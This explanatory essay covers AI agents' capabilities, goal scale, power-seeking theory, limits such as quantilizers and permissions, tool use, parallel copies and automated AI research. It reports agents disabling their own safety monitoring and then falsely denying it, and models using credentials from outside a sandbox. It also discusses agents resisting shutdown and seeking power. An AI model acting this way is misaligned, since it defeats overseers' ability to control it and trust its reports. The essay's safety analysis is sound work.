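An agent with excellent technical skills and mediocre judgment can still change a lot if someone else chooses its projects. The profit agent could draft a bill, model its effect on battery sales and answer every technical question from the committee. If it also had to decide whether to spend two years on the fire-safety rule or on import taxes, a poor choice could waste all of that work.

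### Whole projects and whole businesses

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators compare each agent's work with the human professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. A file that opens correctly but looks amateurish will therefore fail.

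The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

A sixteenfold rise in about a year can come from a much smaller improvement in skill. Suppose a project has ten parts, and the client will accept it only if all ten are good enough. An agent that gets each part right about 69% of the time will complete 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each part right 91.5% of the time will complete about 41%. Steady progress on the parts can therefore look like almost no progress on whole projects for years, followed by a sudden jump.

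A client who hired Fable 5.2 for all these projects would get worse work than a professional's on most of them. But a client who can recognize good work could let the agent try each project first and hire a freelancer for the ones it doesn't do well. Some clients would also accept slightly worse work at a much lower price, which the index doesn't count as success. On the other hand, the test doesn't cover deciding what to ask for, which the client has already done, or anything that happens after the agent delivers the work.

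An agent that runs a business has to decide what to do next and deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The agent could find suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and it did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks available online for $15. A spreadsheet test of pricing would not have revealed most of these mistakes, because many came from dealing with customers who wanted a bargain.

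Anthropic continued the experiment with newer models and better tools, including a database of customers and suppliers. By December 2025, the shop had mostly stopped having unprofitable weeks. The agents were still worse at judgment than at bookkeeping. When an employee suggested agreeing on a fixed price for a large future delivery of onions, the agents favored the deal until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

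## The scale of an agent's goals and the limits placed on them

Suppose two copies of the profit agent have the same skills, tools and budget. One must write a report on battery returns by Friday, and the other must maximize the company's profit forever. Buying a competitor would take a year and wouldn't help with the report, so the first copy has no reason to consider it. The second copy has a reason to do anything that will ever raise profit, which could include building factories, changing laws and acquiring more computing power for itself.

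The two copies differ in the scale of their goals, meaning how far across space and time they care about consequences. Suppose a new factory would cost £10 million and then earn £2 million a year. It loses £8 million over one year, but gains £10 million over ten years and £90 million over fifty. An agent that cares only about this year's profit will reject the factory, even if it is capable of building it.

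### How small tasks could produce large goals

Developers train agents on tasks much shorter than running a company for decades, so training doesn't directly select for goals on that scale. Ngo argues that large goals could develop anyway, as they did in humans. Evolution never rewarded our ancestors for caring about events centuries later or on the other side of the world, yet some people now devote their lives to such things. An agent's goals consist of concepts, which can carry over to new settings. For example, an agent rewarded in a simulation for collecting resources might want as many as possible in the much larger real world. Developers may also want goals to grow this way, because an AI chief executive would have to weigh consequences years ahead.

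A goal may stay tied to its usual context. Ordering ten coffees makes it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but most people order one. They may want to save money, or they may never think of getting a coffee as something to make as probable as possible. Ngo suggests that an AI could treat all its goals in this second way. If a system earned rewards for solving mathematics problems and never had a chance to seize more computers during training, it might have learned to solve problems by thinking about them or to solve them by any available means. Its training record would look the same in both cases.

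Experiments show that an AI system can keep pursuing a learned goal after it stops being useful. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that learned to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. Shields protected it from the monsters, but it kept collecting them in places without monsters. However, collecting too many shields is very different from trying to control the world, and the system was far simpler than today's agents.

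### When seeking power makes sense for an agent

Even an agent with a large goal may not try to gain power. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out conditions of agency, motivation and incentive that an AI would have to meet before it sought power in harmful and unintended ways.

The agency conditions are that planning drives the AI's behaviour, that it sticks to its plans long enough to complete them, and that it considers plans for gaining power. An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, compares an AI that fails the last condition to a sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbour but never thinks of it.

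The motivation conditions require the AI to care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. If a coding task is due in ten minutes, breaking into extra computers might help, but there may not be time. Carlsmith thinks that many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, but that "help this company grow over the next five years" might be long enough. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for instance if an AI understood "harmlessness" to include preventing harm in the distant future.

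The incentive condition is that the AI prefers its best plan for gaining power to its best acceptable alternative. Suppose the profit agent can design a battery worth £8 million or steal a rival's design. The theft would bring in £50 million if it worked and cost £10 million if it failed. With a 20% chance of success, the theft is worth only £2 million on average, so the agent designs its own battery. The theft becomes the better option above a 30% chance of success, and at 90% it is worth £44 million. But if the agent dislikes stealing as much as it would dislike losing £40 million, the theft is worth only £4 million to it at 90%, so it still designs its own battery.

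People can change every number in this calculation. They can protect the rival's computers better, make failure worse for the agent, train the agent to have a stronger dislike of stealing, or give it a better honest option. Carlsmith calls shaping what an AI wants "motivation control" and shaping what it can do "option control". Societies use both to prevent crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by locking doors, and neither has to be perfect.

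Option control stops working if an AI can take over the world easily and in many ways. The AI then has little reason to fear failure, and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Even a slight preference for control could be enough to motivate a takeover. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. In an earlier version of the argument, Carlsmith points out that this only makes sense if the takeover requires very little effort. For example, someone who wanted one paperclip and a week with their family wouldn't leave home for a month of hacking and construction just to be slightly surer about the paperclip.

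### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

Turner and colleagues tried to show mathematically that power is useful for most goals. Their measure of it, POWER, is the average reward an agent could obtain from its current position, taken over many possible goals. The formal definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of (V(s) − R(s))

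The agent's current state is s, and a goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. V(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its current state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. A reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its value if γ is 0.9, and for 90% if γ is 0.99. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

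Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever and gets 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two final states gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three final states, its POWER is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1).

Suppose one action leads to a single final state, such as shutdown, and another lets the agent choose among three. If the four states' rewards are random and independent, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that always does what is best for its goal will take the second action 75% of the time. With 99 final states to choose from instead of three, it would do so 99% of the time.

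The result doesn't depend on the rewards being random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest on one of the three states that the second action can reach. The original theorem showed that at least half of such reassignments favour the action that keeps more options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this bound to three-quarters for an example with one shutdown state and three others.

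An agent's tendency to keep its options open depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose each action first leads to its own intermediate state, which has a random reward, and then to the final states. An agent that cares only about its next reward compares the two intermediate states and is equally likely to choose either action. As it gives more weight to later rewards, its chance of choosing the action that leads to three final states rises towards 75%.

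### Whether the theorems apply to real AI

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems give little support to predictions that AI will disempower humanity. Something can be useful for most goals even if most agents don't pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. More money would help an honest person do almost anything, but they wouldn't rob a bank even if sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent can also pursue something without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. The theorem is about staying switched on and keeping options open, which an agent could do without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

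Thorstad also shows that the counting argument depends on how one divides the world into states, by adding a "Dreamland" to the example. This is a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states, alongside the one shutdown state and three others, the best of the 100 is in Dreamland 96% of the time. The theorem then favours an agent that enters Dreamland, so adding one would be an easy way to make AI safe. If a sensible agent would instead regard all 96 states as much the same, we can't conclude that it will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

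The most important objection for real systems is that their goals aren't random. Someone who can help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values they assign to these four actions would favour a crime, but that doesn't make them likely to commit one. The framework essay makes a similar point about cars. Most arrangements of a car's parts don't work, but that is no reason to expect a car from a factory to break down. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

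Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial reply. If an agent encountered neither shutdown nor some other state during training, swapping the rewards for the two would not have changed its training, so it could have learned a goal that favours either. But it can collect the reward for the other state repeatedly, and the reward for shutdown only once. A patient agent may therefore avoid shutdown in a new situation, even if its designers chose the training rewards carefully. The argument doesn't show that the two goals are equally likely to result from training, and a language model trained on a lot of text about shutdown may not treat it as an unfamiliar state.

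*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea without counting states. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every gamble the other does and at least one more. An agent whose goals we know nothing about is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position improves on every available gamble in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this definition of greater power, because an agent that stays switched on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were switched off.

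Most real choices close off some options and open others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict every such choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that nine of the ten outcomes would satisfy is certain to be satisfied in the first position and has a 92% chance in the second. An agent that only one outcome would satisfy has an 11% chance in the first position and a 25% chance in the second. Which position gives more useful power therefore depends on how many outcomes would satisfy the agent.

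Near-absolute power is easier to make predictions about because it helps with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents that face many strong rivals. One agent can sometimes gain power without another losing it. If everyone in a group would accept any pizza topping a friend suggested, each of them has complete control over the order. But when agents disagree and won't give way, one can usually gain control only if another loses it.

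As Bales and colleagues suggest, both sides would do better to study the goals that AI systems are likely to have. As evidence, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model understood the moral problem, but an agent's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo and colleagues argue that an AI with large, harmful goals would behave well for as long as it expected people to penalize it for misbehaving. The theorems explain why an agent with a long-term goal and no competing motives would want to avoid shutdown, but they can't show how likely training is to produce such an agent.

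### Deadlines, thresholds, prohibitions and permissions

People can also limit what an agent will do or is able to do without making it less intelligent. Each kind of limit has its own weakness and makes the agent less useful in some way.

A deadline rules out plans that would succeed only after it passes. If the profit agent cares only about this quarter's results, it won't spend two years changing a law. But it also won't care about damage that appears next quarter, so it might cancel safety inspections or sell machines that the company will soon need. A faster agent can also do more before the same deadline. Short-term goals also make an agent less useful for long projects, because people have to choose and connect the steps.

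Satisficing means accepting any result that is good enough, such as a profit of £5 million. It removes the agent's reason to keep going from £5 million to £50 million, but the company loses whatever it could have earned above the threshold. The agent could also reach £5 million through fraud, since the rule doesn't favour honest plans. It might even build a second agent that maximizes profit, because that would be a good way to pass the threshold. The limit is even weaker if the agent is told to make £5 million as certain as possible, because it can always try to raise its chance of success, for example from 99% to 99.9%.

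A prohibition rules out an action whatever its benefits. If the profit agent may not pay legislators, it might instead hire their relatives or fund their favourite charities. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, and a more capable agent will find more such workarounds. Broader prohibitions leave fewer gaps but also block useful work. A ban on all contact with officials would prevent bribery, but it would also stop the agent from sending the energy committee an honest safety report.

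A penalty for side effects covers harms that nobody thought to prohibit. The agent reduces each plan's value according to how much else the plan would change. Suppose the profit agent's penalty is £1 for each household affected. Repealing the fire-safety rule is worth £8 million but would affect six million households, which leaves £2 million. A price cut is worth £3 million and would affect 100,000 households, which leaves £2.9 million, so the agent cuts prices.

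This penalty treats a family that gains cheap electricity the same as one whose house burns down. To separate the two, the designers would have to say which changes are bad, which is the problem they hoped to avoid. They must also decide what to compare the result with. If they use the world as it was yesterday, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If they use the world as it would have been without the agent, someone has to predict that world, as they would to measure optimization power. A heavy penalty also rules out large benefits, since curing a common disease would change millions of lives.

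Restricted permissions limit what an agent can do, so they can work even if its goal is harmful. An agent that pursues profit but can't sign contracts can't commit the company to a bad one unless it finds a flaw in the software or persuades a manager to sign. The restriction slows the agent down because its work has to wait for approval. If managers approve everything without reading it, the company still has the delay but gets little protection.

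### Quantilizers

Satisficing fails because it doesn't distinguish ordinary ways of doing well from bizarre ones. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer to make that distinction. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human employee might take, weighted by how likely the employee is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve the goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping the original weights. If q is 1%, it takes an action from the top 1% of what people would ordinarily do.

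This puts a limit on expected harm, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Discarding 99% of the distribution makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before, and the discarded ones impossible. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does, so it can't rise more than a hundredfold either. In general,

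expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base distribution ÷ q

Suppose one employee decision in a million would cause a disaster costing £100 million, and the others do no harm. The expected harm is £100 per decision. For a quantilizer with q = 1%, it is at most £10,000, because the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. The expected harm reaches that limit only if every disastrous decision ranks in the top 1%. If a disastrous decision scored highest, a maximizer would choose it every time, and the expected harm would be £100 million.

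The table shows what the agent gains in return if it judges plans perfectly. The figures use the same two assumptions about the value of the profit agent's plans as the earlier calculation of what wider search is worth.

| Fraction q | Greatest possible increase in expected harm | Average value, normal distribution | Average value, very unequal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behaviour) | none | £1.0m | £1m |
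| 10% | 10 times | £2.8m | £7m |
| 1% | 100 times | £3.7m | £19m |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | £4.4m | £40m |

With normally distributed values, lowering q from 1% to 0.1% adds £0.7 million per plan but allows ten times as much expected harm, which may be a poor trade. With very unequal values, the same change doubles the benefit, so the owners would be more tempted to make it.

A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximizer, as a satisficer might, provided that employees would almost never do so. But its safety depends on the base distribution. If ordinary behaviour is already dangerous, the guarantee is of little use, because it allows up to 100 times as much expected harm. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defends the assumption that ordinary behaviour is not dangerous, on the grounds that people who write an agent's goal may forget some possible failures but ought to remember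 the mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for routine work but less so for an agent with powers that no employee has ever had, because there is no ordinary behaviour to copy.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. If a harmful plan has ten independent steps, each of which an employee would take one time in 100, the employee would complete the plan once in 10²⁰ attempts. A quantilizer that chose each step separately with q = 1% could complete it every time, if each step looked like the best one available. Applying q once to whole plans makes the quantilizer at most 100 times as likely as the employee to complete the harmful plan, but it then can't freely reconsider each step as events unfold.

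A quantilizer's usefulness is limited because it rarely does anything people wouldn't. It might run a very good advertising campaign, but it would be unlikely to find a proof that no mathematician would have tried. It also needs a reliable model of ordinary behaviour. In a discussion of risk-averse AI published by Forethought, a research organization, the proposal's defenders describe how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

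### Whether current agents respect limits

Current agents respect limits most of the time, but not reliably, and they evidently don't need a grand goal to exceed them. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this could be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

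Anthropic tested Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The newer model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

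Even a low rate can matter for an agent that works all day. If the profit agent had a 3.1% chance of using a forbidden password on each of 100 independent occasions, it would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once.

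## Tools, copies and self-improvement

An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and permissions let it take. If the profit agent can only read the sales records, it may work out which discount would sell the most batteries, but someone else has to change the price. An agent's owner can widen or narrow its action space in minutes without changing the model. An agent can also achieve more if many copies of it work at once, or if it helps to build a better model.

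### What an agent's tools let it do

A language model produces only text, so other software has to turn the text into actions. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, the software carries it out, for example by sending an email or changing a price, and returns the result to the model. Without an email tool, a request to send an email has no effect.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three types, and 14 people who checked samples agreed with 81% of its choices.

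| Type of tool | What the agent can do with it | Example | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Find and read data | Search for event tickets | 51% |
| Reasoning | Analyse data or ideas | Work through a biomedical question | 13% |
| Action | Change something outside itself | Send cryptocurrency | 36% |

Only about a third of the tools are action tools, which can alter the outside world, but their share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. Total downloads grew from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

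Stein also separated narrow tools, which work in one restricted setting, from general-purpose ones, such as control of a web browser. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that could act. A browser is a single tool, but an agent might use it to reach a bank, a job site and a planning office, so counting tools is a poor way to measure an action space. A browser is also harder to restrict than a narrow tool. An owner can block a tool that sends cryptocurrency, but blocking a browser to stop an agent from downloading malware would also stop it from downloading files it needs.

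About 90% of downloads were for software and IT work. Outside finance, Stein found few action tools for jobs where decisions have serious consequences, and medical tools tended to process images rather than authorize prescriptions. But the number of published packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Agents are also helping to build tools that expand what they can do. The share of newly published packages with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% over the same 13 months.

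Downloads are better evidence of what agents are able to do than of what they do. Stein had download figures for only a fifth of the packages, couldn't see companies' private tools, and counted each download as one use of every tool in the package. If an email package has one tool for reading messages and three for sending, moving and deleting them, someone who installs it and only reads would count as using 75% action tools. Owners can also limit how far an agent goes without approval. In one survey that Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents did so, typically allowing ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in.

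Ordinary users now have access to personal agents that can take a wide range of actions. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through the accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

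### Acting in the physical world

Some agents can now control robots directly. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the robot was simulated, so it could drop a box or fall over without hurting anyone.

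Google DeepMind tested its robotics models on Mercedes-Benz production lines in a proof of concept announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026). A humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. At that rate, a robot handling 500 parts in a shift would fail on about 20, so a factory would still need people nearby to deal with them. The robot also did only one kind of job, in a setting that people had organized for it, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar warehouse.

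Robots also spread more slowly than software. A developer can copy a program to a thousand robots in an afternoon, but building the robots takes much longer.

### What copies add

Training a leading model takes months, but its developer can then run as many copies as the available computers allow. Each copy starts with the same skills and can work day and night, whereas a company that wants a second expert engineer has to find and hire one.

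Copies can divide up a large job, or they can all attempt the same hard problem until one of them solves it. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance is lower if the copies tend to make the same mistakes, and this strategy only works if someone can recognize the successful attempt.

Mathematics meets that last condition because computers can check proofs. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. This total measures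 effort, not how long one agent would have needed, because many of the 10,000 may have followed dead ends or repeated one another's work.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

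A similar dispute followed Anthropic's search of DNA databases, also in September. About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, or a little over two agent-years, and found a new system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on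 its own?*, 2026).

The two disputes affect how much of the achievement to attribute to the copies, but they don't cast doubt on the proof or on the existence of the enzymes. The agents did an enormous amount of work on a human idea if a person supplied the promising method or told them where to look. But if they found the direction themselves, a company could get discoveries by buying more computing time. Extra copies stop helping when the next step is a laboratory experiment. A month after the announcement, nobody knew what the enzyme system did, and finding out requires such experiments.

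### The limit on parallel work

Some steps have to wait for the results of others. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that such steps limit what a computer can gain from extra processors, and the same reasoning applies to copies of an agent. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and n copies share the rest equally, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

Suppose one copy of the profit agent would need 100 days to prepare its campaign against the fire-safety rule, and five of those days are work that must be done in sequence. Adding copies can shorten the other 95 days but not those five, so it can't make the preparation more than 20 times as fast.

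| Share of the work that must be in sequence | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 0.01% | 10 times | 99 times | 5,000 times | 10,000 times |

When 5% of the work is sequential, the first hundred copies of an agent provide most of the possible speedup, and the next 9,900 add very little. If this had been true of the Navier–Stokes proof, a single agent could have finished it in about 73 days, and nearly all of the 880,000 agent-hours would have been spent waiting or duplicating work. A single agent would have needed 50 years or more only if no more than about 0.01% of the work had been sequential.

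Real teams usually do worse than the formula predicts because it leaves out coordination. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to exchange information, while 10,000 form about 50 million. But the formula also applies only to a job of fixed size, and an owner with more copies may choose a bigger job. For example, a thousand copies can call a thousand customers at once, even though they can't make a single call a thousand times shorter. Running the model faster also helps, because it shortens even the sequential steps.

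### When teams act worse than one agent

Adding agents can also make the results less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks and traced much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

Suppose a battery catches fire in a test. An agent working alone has an 80% chance of reporting it. In a team of five, each agent assumes another will speak up, so each has only a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 67%, lower than for the single agent.

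Appointing one agent as safety lead reliably helped, and so did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help. Both of the measures that worked make it clearer whose job it is to act, and human organizations appoint safety officers for much the same reason.

Groups can also do worse when each user has their own agent than when one agent serves everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) found this in simulations of four settings with shared resources. Suppose ten households each have an agent that charges their home battery, but the cable to their street can charge only five batteries at a time. If every agent starts charging at the cheapest hour, the power fails for all ten homes, whereas a single agent would have charged the batteries in turns. However, one mistake or biased instruction in a shared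 agent would affect everybody.

Agents that run on the same model can also act together by accident, even if they never communicate. Stein describes a possible bank run caused by many financial agents withdrawing money at once, but notes that such harms are still mostly theoretical.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Companies now give some AI research to teams of agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. An AI system that helps with these steps can contribute to a better system, which then helps more. A developer can run many copies of an AI researcher and upgrade all of them as soon as a better model is ready.

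Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote in mid-2026, "We are not there yet." It also reported that its engineers were releasing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't mean eight times the progress, because agents can write code that is needlessly long or that nobody would have bothered to write before.

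The loop speeds up over time only if each doubling of the AI's capability speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next doubling. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the capability of a company's AI, and each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling takes 1.25 times as much work as the last, the next will arrive in 10 months and the one after that in just over eight. If each takes twice as much work, the next will arrive in 16 months, and progress will slow down even though the AI keeps getting better at research. In the faster case, the periods would keep shrinking, and an infinite number of doublings would fit within six years. Some physical limit would intervene first, but the calculation can't show which one or when.

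### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about the loop comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

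The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, which would make the recent gains look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Like Epoch's own index, Anthropic's version can't show how much faster useful ability is growing.

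METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgment that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

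Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

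The redactions give readers a reason to widen METR's already wide range, but not to dismiss the estimate. METR took no payment, saw far more than it could publish, and stated openly what it had to leave out. Not all of its conclusions suited Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

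### Whether computing power limits the loop

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and agents can't make a two-week training run finish in a day by thinking faster. Chan and colleagues cite several papers that argue a shortage of computing power could reduce any acceleration. The copies also need chips, so a company that runs more agents may have fewer chips left for experiments.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) takes this limit into account and estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double overall progress. Cotra did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

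AI progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If both used to contribute equally and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

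speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same amount of compute for experiments, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, as if they had ten days to work in for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

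Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about 12. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because people find it hard to judge how much a tool speeds them up. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

The estimate of ten is also sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Under that assumption, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, it takes only 3.7 times the labour, and if the exponents are swapped, it takes 21 times.

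Under the square-root formula, extra labour can also make up for a shortage of experiments without limit, since a hundred times the labour always gives ten times the speed. According to the bottleneck argument, there is a limit. If half of a research project is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten or skip, even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed, as in Amdahl's law. Agents might loosen this limit by catching errors before an expensive run, learning more from small experiments, or choosing experiments better. But choosing experiments better depends on research judgment, which OpenAI's staff have described as a weakness of their agents.

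According to Chan and Huamani, METR has so far found no shortage of computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A bottleneck might still appear later. If agents do ten times as much thinking and coding as people used to, experiments take up a larger share of the remaining time, so each further improvement in the agents helps less.

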